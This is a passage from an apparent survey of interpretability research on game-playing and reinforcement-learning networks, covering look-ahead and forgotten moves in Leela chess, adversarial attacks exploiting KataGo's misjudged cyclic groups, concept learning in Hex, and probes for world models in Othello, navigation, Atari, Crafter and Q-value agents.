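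The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate than in lines that don't. In longer lines without checkmate, a neighboring head, L12H17, seems to play a similar role. No single head stood out in three-move puzzles where neither the reply nor the follow-up lands on the square the first move went to. The best-understood circuit therefore accounts for only part of the network's look-ahead.

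Cruz also found signs that the network weighs alternatives. In 609 puzzles with two first moves of about equal strength, disrupting the square of a follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the follow-up move counts in favor of the line it belongs to. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

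### Reading a move at every layer

Both of these studies relied mainly on puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network's failures. They used the logit lens, which shows what the network would output if it stopped at a given layer. To read layer 12, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head.

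Moves read out from later layers were stronger. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 609 for layer 0, 1082 for layer 10, 1356 for layer 12, 1670 for layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. But the ranking of moves had little in common with the final ranking until the last few layers, and the correct move often ranked first at one layer and then fell at a later one.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They applied the earlier study's difficulty filters and also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct moves before it are on the board. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while the same filters left 23,601 solved ones. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

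### A forgotten checkmate

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses. The table shows the probability of each of four queen moves at different depths.

| Layer | Takes f1, check (wins) | Takes h2, check | Retreats to c8 | Retreats to d7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
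| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The early figures are probably not due to look-ahead. At layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and the winning move happens to be one of them. The change at layer 12 is stronger evidence of look-ahead, because the winning capture rises to 88% while the tempting capture on h2 falls almost to zero. Cutting the connection from the follow-up's destination to f1 in L12H12, a head in that layer, lowered the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even that small final probability depended on look-ahead.

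The last two layers then move most of the probability to quiet retreats. The network moves its queen to c8, which Stockfish scores as losing by about five pawns. The value head also misjudges the position at first, giving Black only a 1.4% chance of winning. Its estimate rises to 99.8% after the capture on f1 and falls to 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

In another case of a forgotten checkmate, the probabilities were much closer. Black could sacrifice the queen on b1 and then checkmate with a rook on a1, but the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%.

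### Look-ahead still works in forgotten puzzles

An intermediate layer could pick the correct move by luck, as layer 0 did above, so the network may not have looked ahead in a forgotten puzzle. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up move's destination square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

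These results show that the look-ahead mechanism is active in many forgotten puzzles, but not that it produced the intermediate answer in every one. A narrower test covered forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the same connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, other routes or simpler rules kept the move first.

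In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice after the final layer's attention step. It loses that rank in the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

The errors follow a pattern. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of puzzles involve a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. In 97.0%, its value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. This pattern matters because selecting puzzles that the final layer gets wrong will always make an earlier layer look better by comparison. Random disturbance in the last layer would also produce some forgotten puzzles, but it would not replace sacrifices with quiet moves so consistently.

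### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe moves. They measured how much each layer's choices improve a concept c, such as king safety, as scored by Stockfish 8:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

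To test whether this preference affects the outcome, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction in a layer's activations that most increased the full network's preference for a concept. They then shifted the activations along or against that direction. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

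This is good causal evidence that putting less weight on safety leads the network to the correct move in most forgotten puzzles. It is weaker evidence that a safety preference normally makes the network drop the move. The edit was large, about half the average size of the layer's activations, and nearly nine in ten of the forgotten puzzles call for a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggression might help. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than restore forgotten moves. Going by the published percentages, these newly solved puzzles made up a little under half of the 519 gains. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the circuit behind the preference and that Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever the network uses.

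The network's quiet moves look like a habit that usually helps but that it also applies in the wrong positions. Many of these moves lose quickly, and the value head rates the resulting positions as losing, so safety isn't a learned goal in the sense of an outcome the network competently brings about.

### What the training target favored

The policy head is trained to imitate search, so it might have learned to prefer the quiet moves because the search preferred them. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

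The checkmate on f1 shows how the search can correct the policy. The search scores a position as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is about +1 after the winning capture and about −0.99 after the retreat to c8. The policy gives the capture a probability of only 5.8%, but that is enough for the search to try it fairly soon. The search then spends most of its remaining visits on the capture because its value is so high. Training on this position would have pushed the policy head strongly towards the capture.

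Sandmann and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the network and not to its training objective. Their explanation is that caution was usually right in training, where these positions most likely never occurred, and that the network learned to be cautious even where caution is wrong. The final layer adds about 600 rating points to the network's strength even though it discards these solutions, which fits this explanation. It remains an inference, because nobody has examined checkpoints to see when the preference formed or trained a network on more sacrifices to see whether it weakens.

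The way this network learned may have contributed. Jenner and colleagues note that it trained on searches by an earlier network and did not generate its own games. Its mistakes therefore did not influence which positions it trained on. It is an open question whether a network that trains on its own games forgets fewer solutions.

### From a circuit to a prediction

The look-ahead circuit is active both when the network wins and when it misses a checkmate. Someone who had found only that circuit would predict the correct move in both cases. Predicting the actual move also requires knowing which other computations influence the output in that position, and how strongly. Similarly, in the cheese maze, Turner's team found the channels that locate the cheese but not the part of the network that weighs it against the corner.

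A wrong move also doesn't show that the network is unable to find the right one. This matters less for the complete engine, because search can still solve the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time. On those puzzles, search takes longer with the final layer's policy than with a policy read from layer 13, but on solved puzzles the final layer's policy makes it faster.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason may be more exposed to this problem than Leela. Leela's search can find a move that the policy head rates at 6% and turn it into a strong training target. A language model instead writes several attempts at an answer, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. It has no search tree to correct its initial output probabilities, so if a habit keeps it from ever writing the right solution, training cannot reinforce that solution.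 The researchers offer this as an analogy and did not test it on a language model.

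## Go and Hex: what self-play teaches late or not at all

Unlike the Leela chess network, a program trained by ordinary self-play generates its own games, so its current play determines which positions it learns from. Go programs trained this way beat the best human players, but they were slow to learn a tactic that beginners pick up early, and they badly misjudge one kind of position that amateurs handle easily.

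### A few rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot legally fill either one first.

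A ladder is a chase in which the defender's group has one liberty left and extends by a stone, the attacker blocks, and the same situation recurs one step further along a diagonal. If the chase reaches the edge of the board, the attacker captures the whole group. If it runs into one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes. Neither side has a real choice of moves, but the sequence can last dozens of moves, and its outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

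A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a closed loop. Such groups are rare in normal play.

### How late ladders appear

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, understood ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found the same in an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that won all 20 of its games against top professionals. The researchers tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training. It improved, got worse each time they reduced the learning rate, and then recovered, but it never stopped making mistakes. Quadrupling the search helped but did not eliminate the errors. Facebook AI (2019), which ran the project, suggested that the network learns ladders by brute force, one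 length at a time, and does not generalize from individual examples as people do.

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the computation itself in Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero with 40 layers of 256 channels. Du made 50 pairs of artificial boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. Without a breaker, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave 3.4%. Du then patched activations from the breaker board into the other board and measured how much of this difference they carried over:

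$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%. The signal also appears about as early as it can. Each layer moves information by at most two points, so in Du's example a breaker cannot influence the ladder move before about the fourth layer. Channel 118 clearly differs between the two boards by that layer.

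When Du moved a stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 hardly did, so the channel does not detect ladders themselves. It seems to record that a stone stands in a certain diagonal direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. Ladders running in the other three directions have their own early channels. Du's experiments give good causal evidence about one input to the decision, much like the evidence about the cheese channels in the maze agent. It is less clear how the network builds the channel, because 154 earlier components that Du identified as important accounted for only about 40% of its effect. Du also used ladders of just two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones.

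Later programs mostly avoided the problem. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, receives the outcome of ladders from a hand-written routine as part of its input.

### Safe until the last move

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo plays well above the best human level. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudged large cyclic groups. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost such a group.

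Search helped less than it did with Leela's forgotten checkmates. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, and in five positions from lost games, KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion visits. In the chess puzzles, the value head usually recognized the right move once search had tried it. In these Go positions the value estimate is wrong too, so search doesn't reveal the danger until it reaches the capture. The games fit this explanation, since KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture when it searched more, compared with 6.4 when it searched less.

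Separately trained Go programs share this misjudgment. A Go expert on the team learned to exploit it by hand and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, and other players have done the same against several more programs.

### Comparing near-identical boards

To find where the network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones. The loop was complete on one board and broken or unfinished on the other. They chose the changes so that the best move, the liberty counts and which groups lived or died stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point. A good player would judge both boards alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. In a control pair, the loop was already broken on both boards.

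They also compared nine checkpoints without search. The middle one was the network they had attacked. The last two had trained partly on cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers added after learning of the flaw. On a board with a cyclic group, the activations of all nine were similar up to about layer 11. In later layers, the two retrained checkpoints diverged from the rest, sharply from about layer 21. Ordinary training over a similar number of steps produced much smaller differences.

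At layer 26, the same two or three of the 256 channels stood out in two comparisons, one between the original and retrained networks on one board, and the other between complete and broken loops in the original network. Their activations differed over the entire board. The difference was fainter when the cyclic group really was safe, and absent in the control pair.

These comparisons narrow the search for the cause but do not identify it. The researchers note that the trouble seems to start before layer 26. A simpler possibility is that the channels carry the network's evaluation of who is winning. Breaking the loop changes that evaluation, so the channels would differ too, probably across the whole board. They would differ less when the group is safe and not at all in the control pair, which is what the researchers saw. Wang and colleagues did not edit the network, so they did not test whether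 the evaluation depends on these channels. Patching the channels from one board of a pair into the other would test this, but it would not show whether they detect loops or only pass on an earlier mistake.

### Counting around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed a mechanism. A convolutional network passes information between neighboring points, so it has to judge a large group by adding up local counts. Suppose each stone i passes to its neighbor j the number of eyes on its own side:

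$$m_{i \to j} = e_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the number of eyes at stone i, and the sum runs over its other neighbors in the group. In a group without loops, the formula gives the right total, because each eye reaches each stone by only one route. In a loop, the count returns to where it started, and the network adds it again. If information moves two points per layer, as in Leela Zero, it can circle a loop of 20 stones four times in 40 layers, and one eye will count as four.

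Wu, who developed KataGo, first proposed a hypothesis about liberties, but in comments on Du's post he recommended studying eyes first. In training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe, whatever surrounds them, so a network that overcounts eyes should confidently predict that the group will survive. The value of extra liberties depends on the position, so overcounting them would have less consistent effects. Overcounting eyes would therefore explain both the direction of KataGo's error and its confidence. This remains a hypothesis, since neither Wang and colleagues nor Du traced such a count in a network.

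### Retraining narrows the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. Within months, the original attacker almost never beat KataGo when KataGo used search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it won 47% of games, again by capturing cyclic groups. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated this test on later versions. They also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. The table shows how often each network lost to an attacker trained against it.

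| Network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo 2022, no cyclic positions | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 59% | 42% (65,536) |

The attackers trained differently, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 does not mean that KataGo got worse. With 4,096 visits, every retrained network did better against its attacker than the original had, but all remained vulnerable. The network from the nine rounds was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo.

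The new attackers varied the size and position of the loop and the stones inside it, differences that human players find minor. The retrained networks apparently learned to recognize the kinds of loops they had seen, not a general rule for judging loops. This is an inference from behavior, since Tseng and colleagues did not examine the networks' activations.

To test whether convolution was to blame, they also trained a transformer by self-play until it reached roughly top human strength. An attacker still beat it in 78% of games with 65,536 visits, and they concluded that self-play was a likely remaining cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) present evidence that complicates that conclusion in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. From openings that already contained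 a cyclic group, the original attacker beat the purely convolutional network 70% of the time and a network with some transformer layers 24% of the time. A probe for the outcome of ladders was right 59% of the time on the convolutional network and 80% on the one with transformer layers.

The flaw can therefore arise without self-play and without a purely convolutional network, though the architecture affects how severe it is. Cyclic groups are rare in both kinds of training data, human games and self-play. The 24% may be too favorable, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and new attackers defeated KataGo's defenses.

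### Hex: acting on a concept before encoding it

In Hex, players take turns placing pieces permanently on six-sided cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent on a 9 × 9 board at 21 checkpoints. They looked at nine patterns that human players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can complete the connection by taking the other.

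The researchers tested separately whether the network represents a pattern and whether the agent acts on it. To test representation, they trained linear probes to detect the pattern and subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on boards with scrambled cells. To test behavior, they built 100 positions for each pattern. In most of them, the agent wins only if it responds correctly. Chess researchers probed AlphaZero for concepts in a similar way, but without matching tests of behavior.

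The full agent, with search, began to pass these tests about halfway through training, before the policy head could pass them on its own. Behavior also started to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search.

This order makes sense because search can find the second cell of a bridge by trying it and seeing that every other move loses. For the same reason, an agent can pass the test without a concept of a bridge. The researchers acknowledge that all these positions could reduce to blocking a chain that is about to win. They also found that the correct move began to stand out from the alternatives before the agent could reliably pass the tests, so some useful information may appear earlier than the probes suggest. They did not edit the network to see whether its moves depend on what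 the probes detect.

The agent did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. At the end of training, it still filled them in 25% of the tests. The probes also detected these patterns less well, so the network was weaker at both representing the concept and using it.

### Could the games have predicted these gaps?

The wasted moves in Hex follow from the reward, which depends only on who wins. Once a position is won whatever the agent plays, every move has the same value. The search then divides its visits roughly as the policy head already suggests, so the training target barely changes the policy. This explanation predicts that agents waste moves mainly when the winner is already settled. Lovering and colleagues give a similar explanation, but only after seeing the results.

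The games support a weaker prediction about ladders. Players who can foresee the outcome seldom play a ladder to the end, so long ladders are rare in self-play. Du suggests this is why Leela Zero judges them poorly. But the rarity of long ladders does not obviously explain why Leela Zero also did worse on ladders that had just begun.

Cyclic groups are uncommon in KataGo's games, but so are countless other positions that it plays well. An error that both sides share is a stronger warning sign than rarity. If both copies of a network wrongly rate a group as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and self-play produces few games that would correct the estimate. Some such errors will probably survive, but we can't tell which ones from this alone.

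Frequency alone also doesn't reliably predict what retraining will achieve. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels removed most of the failures, whereas Tseng and colleagues used 18% of games and their network still lost to new attackers. The Go test is harder because an attacker searches for the worst case, while CoinRun levels are random. A forecast would need to specify how the network generalizes from the loops it has seen to others.

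Checking such forecasts requires positions with known answers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that prove whether a group can survive and proposes using their results to evaluate AlphaZero-like networks. Researchers could then look for misjudged groups without first training an opponent to find them.

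## Probes for world models inside agents

The kernels in the Sokoban network encode what a push does to a box, so that network contains part of a model of its game. Researchers have looked for such world models in many other networks, but they don't all use the term in the same way. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can refer to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of model. It is especially easy to confuse the claim that a network encodes the present state of its environment, such as where the walls are, with the claim that it encodes how actions change that state, such as where the agent will be after a step forward. A network could encode the present state without encoding how actions change it.

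### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a precise definition of the claim about states. The network receives observations of a world and turns them into activations z. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers a simplified description of the world from them:

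$$g(z) = \varphi(w)$$

Here w is the actual state of the world, and φ is a function that extracts the description, for example the coordinates of the cheese in a maze. The definition would be too easy to satisfy on its own, so three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- A world model is learned only if no equally simple function recovers the description from the network's input. If a linear probe can read the coordinates straight from the screen, finding them in the activations shows nothing about the network.
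- It is emergent only if no equally simple function recovers the description from the output. A network trained to report the cheese's position has to represent it.
- It is causal only if it determines some aspect of the output. Researchers test this by editing the description inside the network.

The definition does not cover the effects of actions, a topic left to future work. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means an estimate of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent with such an estimate can simulate a plan before acting on it.

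### The Othello template

The standard method for finding a state model comes from work on a network trained without rewards. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The network learned to predict the next move, not to win, using only lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second network, whose training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, did almost as well (0.02%), so memorized games can't explain the result.

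The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to read a disc's colour, while the network records whether the disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes trained to read whose disc it was were right on 99.6% of squares.

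To test whether the network uses this board, both teams edited the activations to flip a disc and checked the predicted moves against the legal moves on the edited board. Without an edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors. Adding the probe's direction to the activations reduced the average to 0.10. Li and colleagues had similar success even with boards that no legal game can produce.

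The editing step is essential because a network can encode the board linearly without using it to choose moves, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports for a one-layer Othello network. Even in the full-size network, the encoded board does not fully explain how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few squares are empty.

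They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes its predictions. The network therefore represents what a completed move did, but this does not show that it works out what a future move would do.

### Maps in blind navigators

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward can produce a state model. They trained agents with a variant of PPO to reach given coordinates in simulated houses, rewarding them for progress and for arriving. The agents knew their position and heading relative to the start, but could not see or feel walls. Their memory was a list of numbers with no spatial layout, unlike the board-shaped memory of the Sokoban agents.

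In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. They performed better when they could remember more of the past, up to about 1,000 steps. A linear classifier predicted from an agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent's last move had hit something. A separate decoder used the memory to draw a floor plan of the area around the agent's route. Its overlap with the true plan was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network moved along the same route. The maps are rough, but training clearly added spatial information to the memory.

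After an agent finished a trip, the researchers also copied its memory into a second agent, which had learned to use such memories, and sent the second agent on the same trip. Path efficiency, which compares the route taken with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. Not all of this gain came from the copied memory, since a second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%. A memory from an untrained network was no better than an empty one. The copied memory worked equally well for the return trip, so it is more than a list of moves to repeat.

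These maps are learned and emergent, but the evidence that they cause the agent's behavior is incomplete. The transplants show that another agent can learn to use the memory, and the memory limits show that the original agent needs information from far back. A more direct test would be to write a false wall into the map and see whether the original agent walks around it.

The maps also depend on the training conditions. When the researchers trained an agent in only one house, it memorized the shortest paths there and failed everywhere else. The agents trained in many houses kept little trace of their detours, which don't matter for reaching the goal. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. They conjecture that maps form only when the task has no easier solution. If so, whether an agent builds a map depends on what it can see as well as on its reward.

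### Networks trained to simulate or imitate

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks trained to generate the next frames of Atari games so that agents can train inside the simulation. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, while probes on raw pixels did worse than guessing the average. The probes recovered the ball's vertical position less accurately (0.58 and 0.57). They recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did probes on the pixels, so these variables do not meet the condition for a learned world model.

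The evidence that IRIS uses these variables is weaker than for Othello. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more. Larger shifts in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also doesn't show that the predicted ball moved to the right place. Because the probes used single frames, they show little about how the networks represent motion, which a simulator must get right.

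OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, learned by behavioral cloning, which means copying recorded demonstrations. In the abstract of *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) describe it as trained with policy-based reinforcement learning, and they regard behavioral cloning, the method given in their background section, as a special case of this. But its training used no reward, so it is not evidence about reinforcement learning and has more in common with the Othello network than with the blind navigators.

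Probes trained on OpenVLA's internal activations predicted how its representation of a scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps better than probes trained on its representation of the current input. This could mean that OpenVLA has learned how scenes change from one step to the next. But the activations may also contain the action that the model is about to take, and a probe that can read the action can learn its usual effects from its own training.

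### Changing one fact in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that learned from reward in Crafter, a simpler relative of *Craftax*. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. It was trained with PPO for 10 billion steps and had no memory. The researchers changed one fact at a time in the agent's observations and compared the critic's value estimates.

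For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers took the moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and made versions of them with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. If the critic has learned the rule, its estimate should be highest when both are present.

| Facts changed | Expected effect on the value estimate | States | As expected |
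|---|---|---:|---:|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Higher when ripe | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Visible water, thirst, health | Water adds most when the agent is thirsty and weak | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Visible cow, hunger, health | Cow adds most when the agent is hungry and weak | 9,692 | 83.24% |

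A critic could pass the pickaxe tests without connecting the pickaxe to the diamond. If it added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe, it would still give the highest value to the version with both. A stricter test would check that the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present. The water test makes this kind of comparison. At low health, visible water added more value when the agent was thirsty than when it was not in 98.47% of states, which a fixed bonus for water could not produce.

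Because the critic has no memory, it also uses the agent's possessions as a shortcut to estimate how many achievements are still to come. When the researchers swapped the agent's possessions between early and late points in an episode, the late possessions lowered the estimate in both settings in 89.06% of 10,000 pairs. This shortcut can hide what the critic has learned about the rules. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe.

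Naderi and colleagues repeated the tests at checkpoints throughout training. The results were noisy before the agent had collected an item and improved as the agent became more successful. It collected a diamond in 0.7% of episodes after 100 million steps, 14.9% after 1 billion and 30.5% after 10 billion. These results come from one seed and don't show whether the critic's knowledge improved the agent's play or the critic learned from the agent's successes.

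The study gives good evidence that the critic's estimates reflect some of the conditions for earning reward. This doesn't require a transition model, because a critic can learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together lead to reward without learning to predict what the screen will look like after the next action.

### Recovering transitions from Q-values

A value estimate combines what will happen with how much reward it will bring. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how to separate the two when an agent has learned values for several goals. They use Q-values, which give the expected return after taking action a in state s. For each goal g, exact Q-values satisfy

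$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_g(s'), \qquad M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$$

Here $M_g(s')$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$ plus the discounted value of being there. An investigator who knows the rewards, the policy and the Q-values can calculate every $M_g(s')$. The transition probabilities are then the only unknowns, and each goal gives one equation for them.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. In A, the agent always tries to move, which takes it to B with probability p and otherwise leaves it in A. Arriving in B earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so M(B) = 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose Q-value for moving is 0.976 must have M(A) = 0.9 × 0.976 = 0.878. Solving the equation for p gives

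$$p = \frac{Q - M(A)}{M(B) - M(A)} = \frac{0.976 - 0.878}{1 - 0.878} \approx 0.8$$

The Q-value therefore implies that the move works 80% of the time, although the agent never estimated this number separately. The calculation is sensitive to small errors, since a Q-value 0.01 lower would give about 74%.

The method fails if M(A) and M(B) are equal, because the Q-value is then the same whatever p is. This happens in mazes, where two squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value. A second goal that is closer to one of them can resolve the ambiguity. With three possible next states there are two unknown probabilities, so one goal is no longer enough.

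Letcher and colleagues prove general versions of these conditions. If the environment has finitely many states and no randomness, one goal is enough for almost any reward function. If actions have random outcomes, the agent generally needs as many goals as there are states, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. Q-values for many policies and discount factors cannot generally make up for having only one goal.

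For larger problems, the researchers use P-learning, which starts with a guess at the transition model and adjusts it until it fits the Q-values. They tested it on an agent that had learned to move a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model did almost as well as the best possible ones on new goals, including target velocities the agent had never trained on. Across network sizes, agents that earned higher returns also had more accurate recovered models.

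This is the strongest evidence here that training on reward can leave information about transitions in a network. Some of the accuracy may come from P-learning itself, because it fits a separate model with its own assumptions. The results also don't show that the agent uses this information to choose actions. The method needs Q-values and a fully observed environment, whereas most of the agents in earlier sections learned a policy and state values.

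### Must a general agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices alone can reveal the transition function, provided the agent is capable enough. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, and its rules never change;
- the agent accepts goals as input, including sequences of subgoals and choices between them, and its policy isn't random;
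- for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

In the proof, an investigator offers the agent bets on its environment. Suppose the investigator wants to know how often a step on ice succeeds, and the true rate is 80%. The investigator gives the agent the goal of attempting the step ten times and succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first action reveals which one it has chosen.

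When r is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance and is the better choice. When r is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance and is better. An optimal agent therefore switches between 7 and 8, which shows that the success rate is close to 80%. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but its guaranteed level of success limits how far off it can be. The error in the recovered probability is at most

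$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.20 at n = 10 and 0.06 at n = 100. Agents that can manage longer goals must therefore encode more accurate information. The theorem does not apply to agents that need to achieve only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even partial information about the probabilities from these agents' policies.

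In a test environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered accurate models even though their agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment, and the agents need to be competent at fewer goals. Random policies still reveal the transitions, but less precisely, and δ must be below one half.

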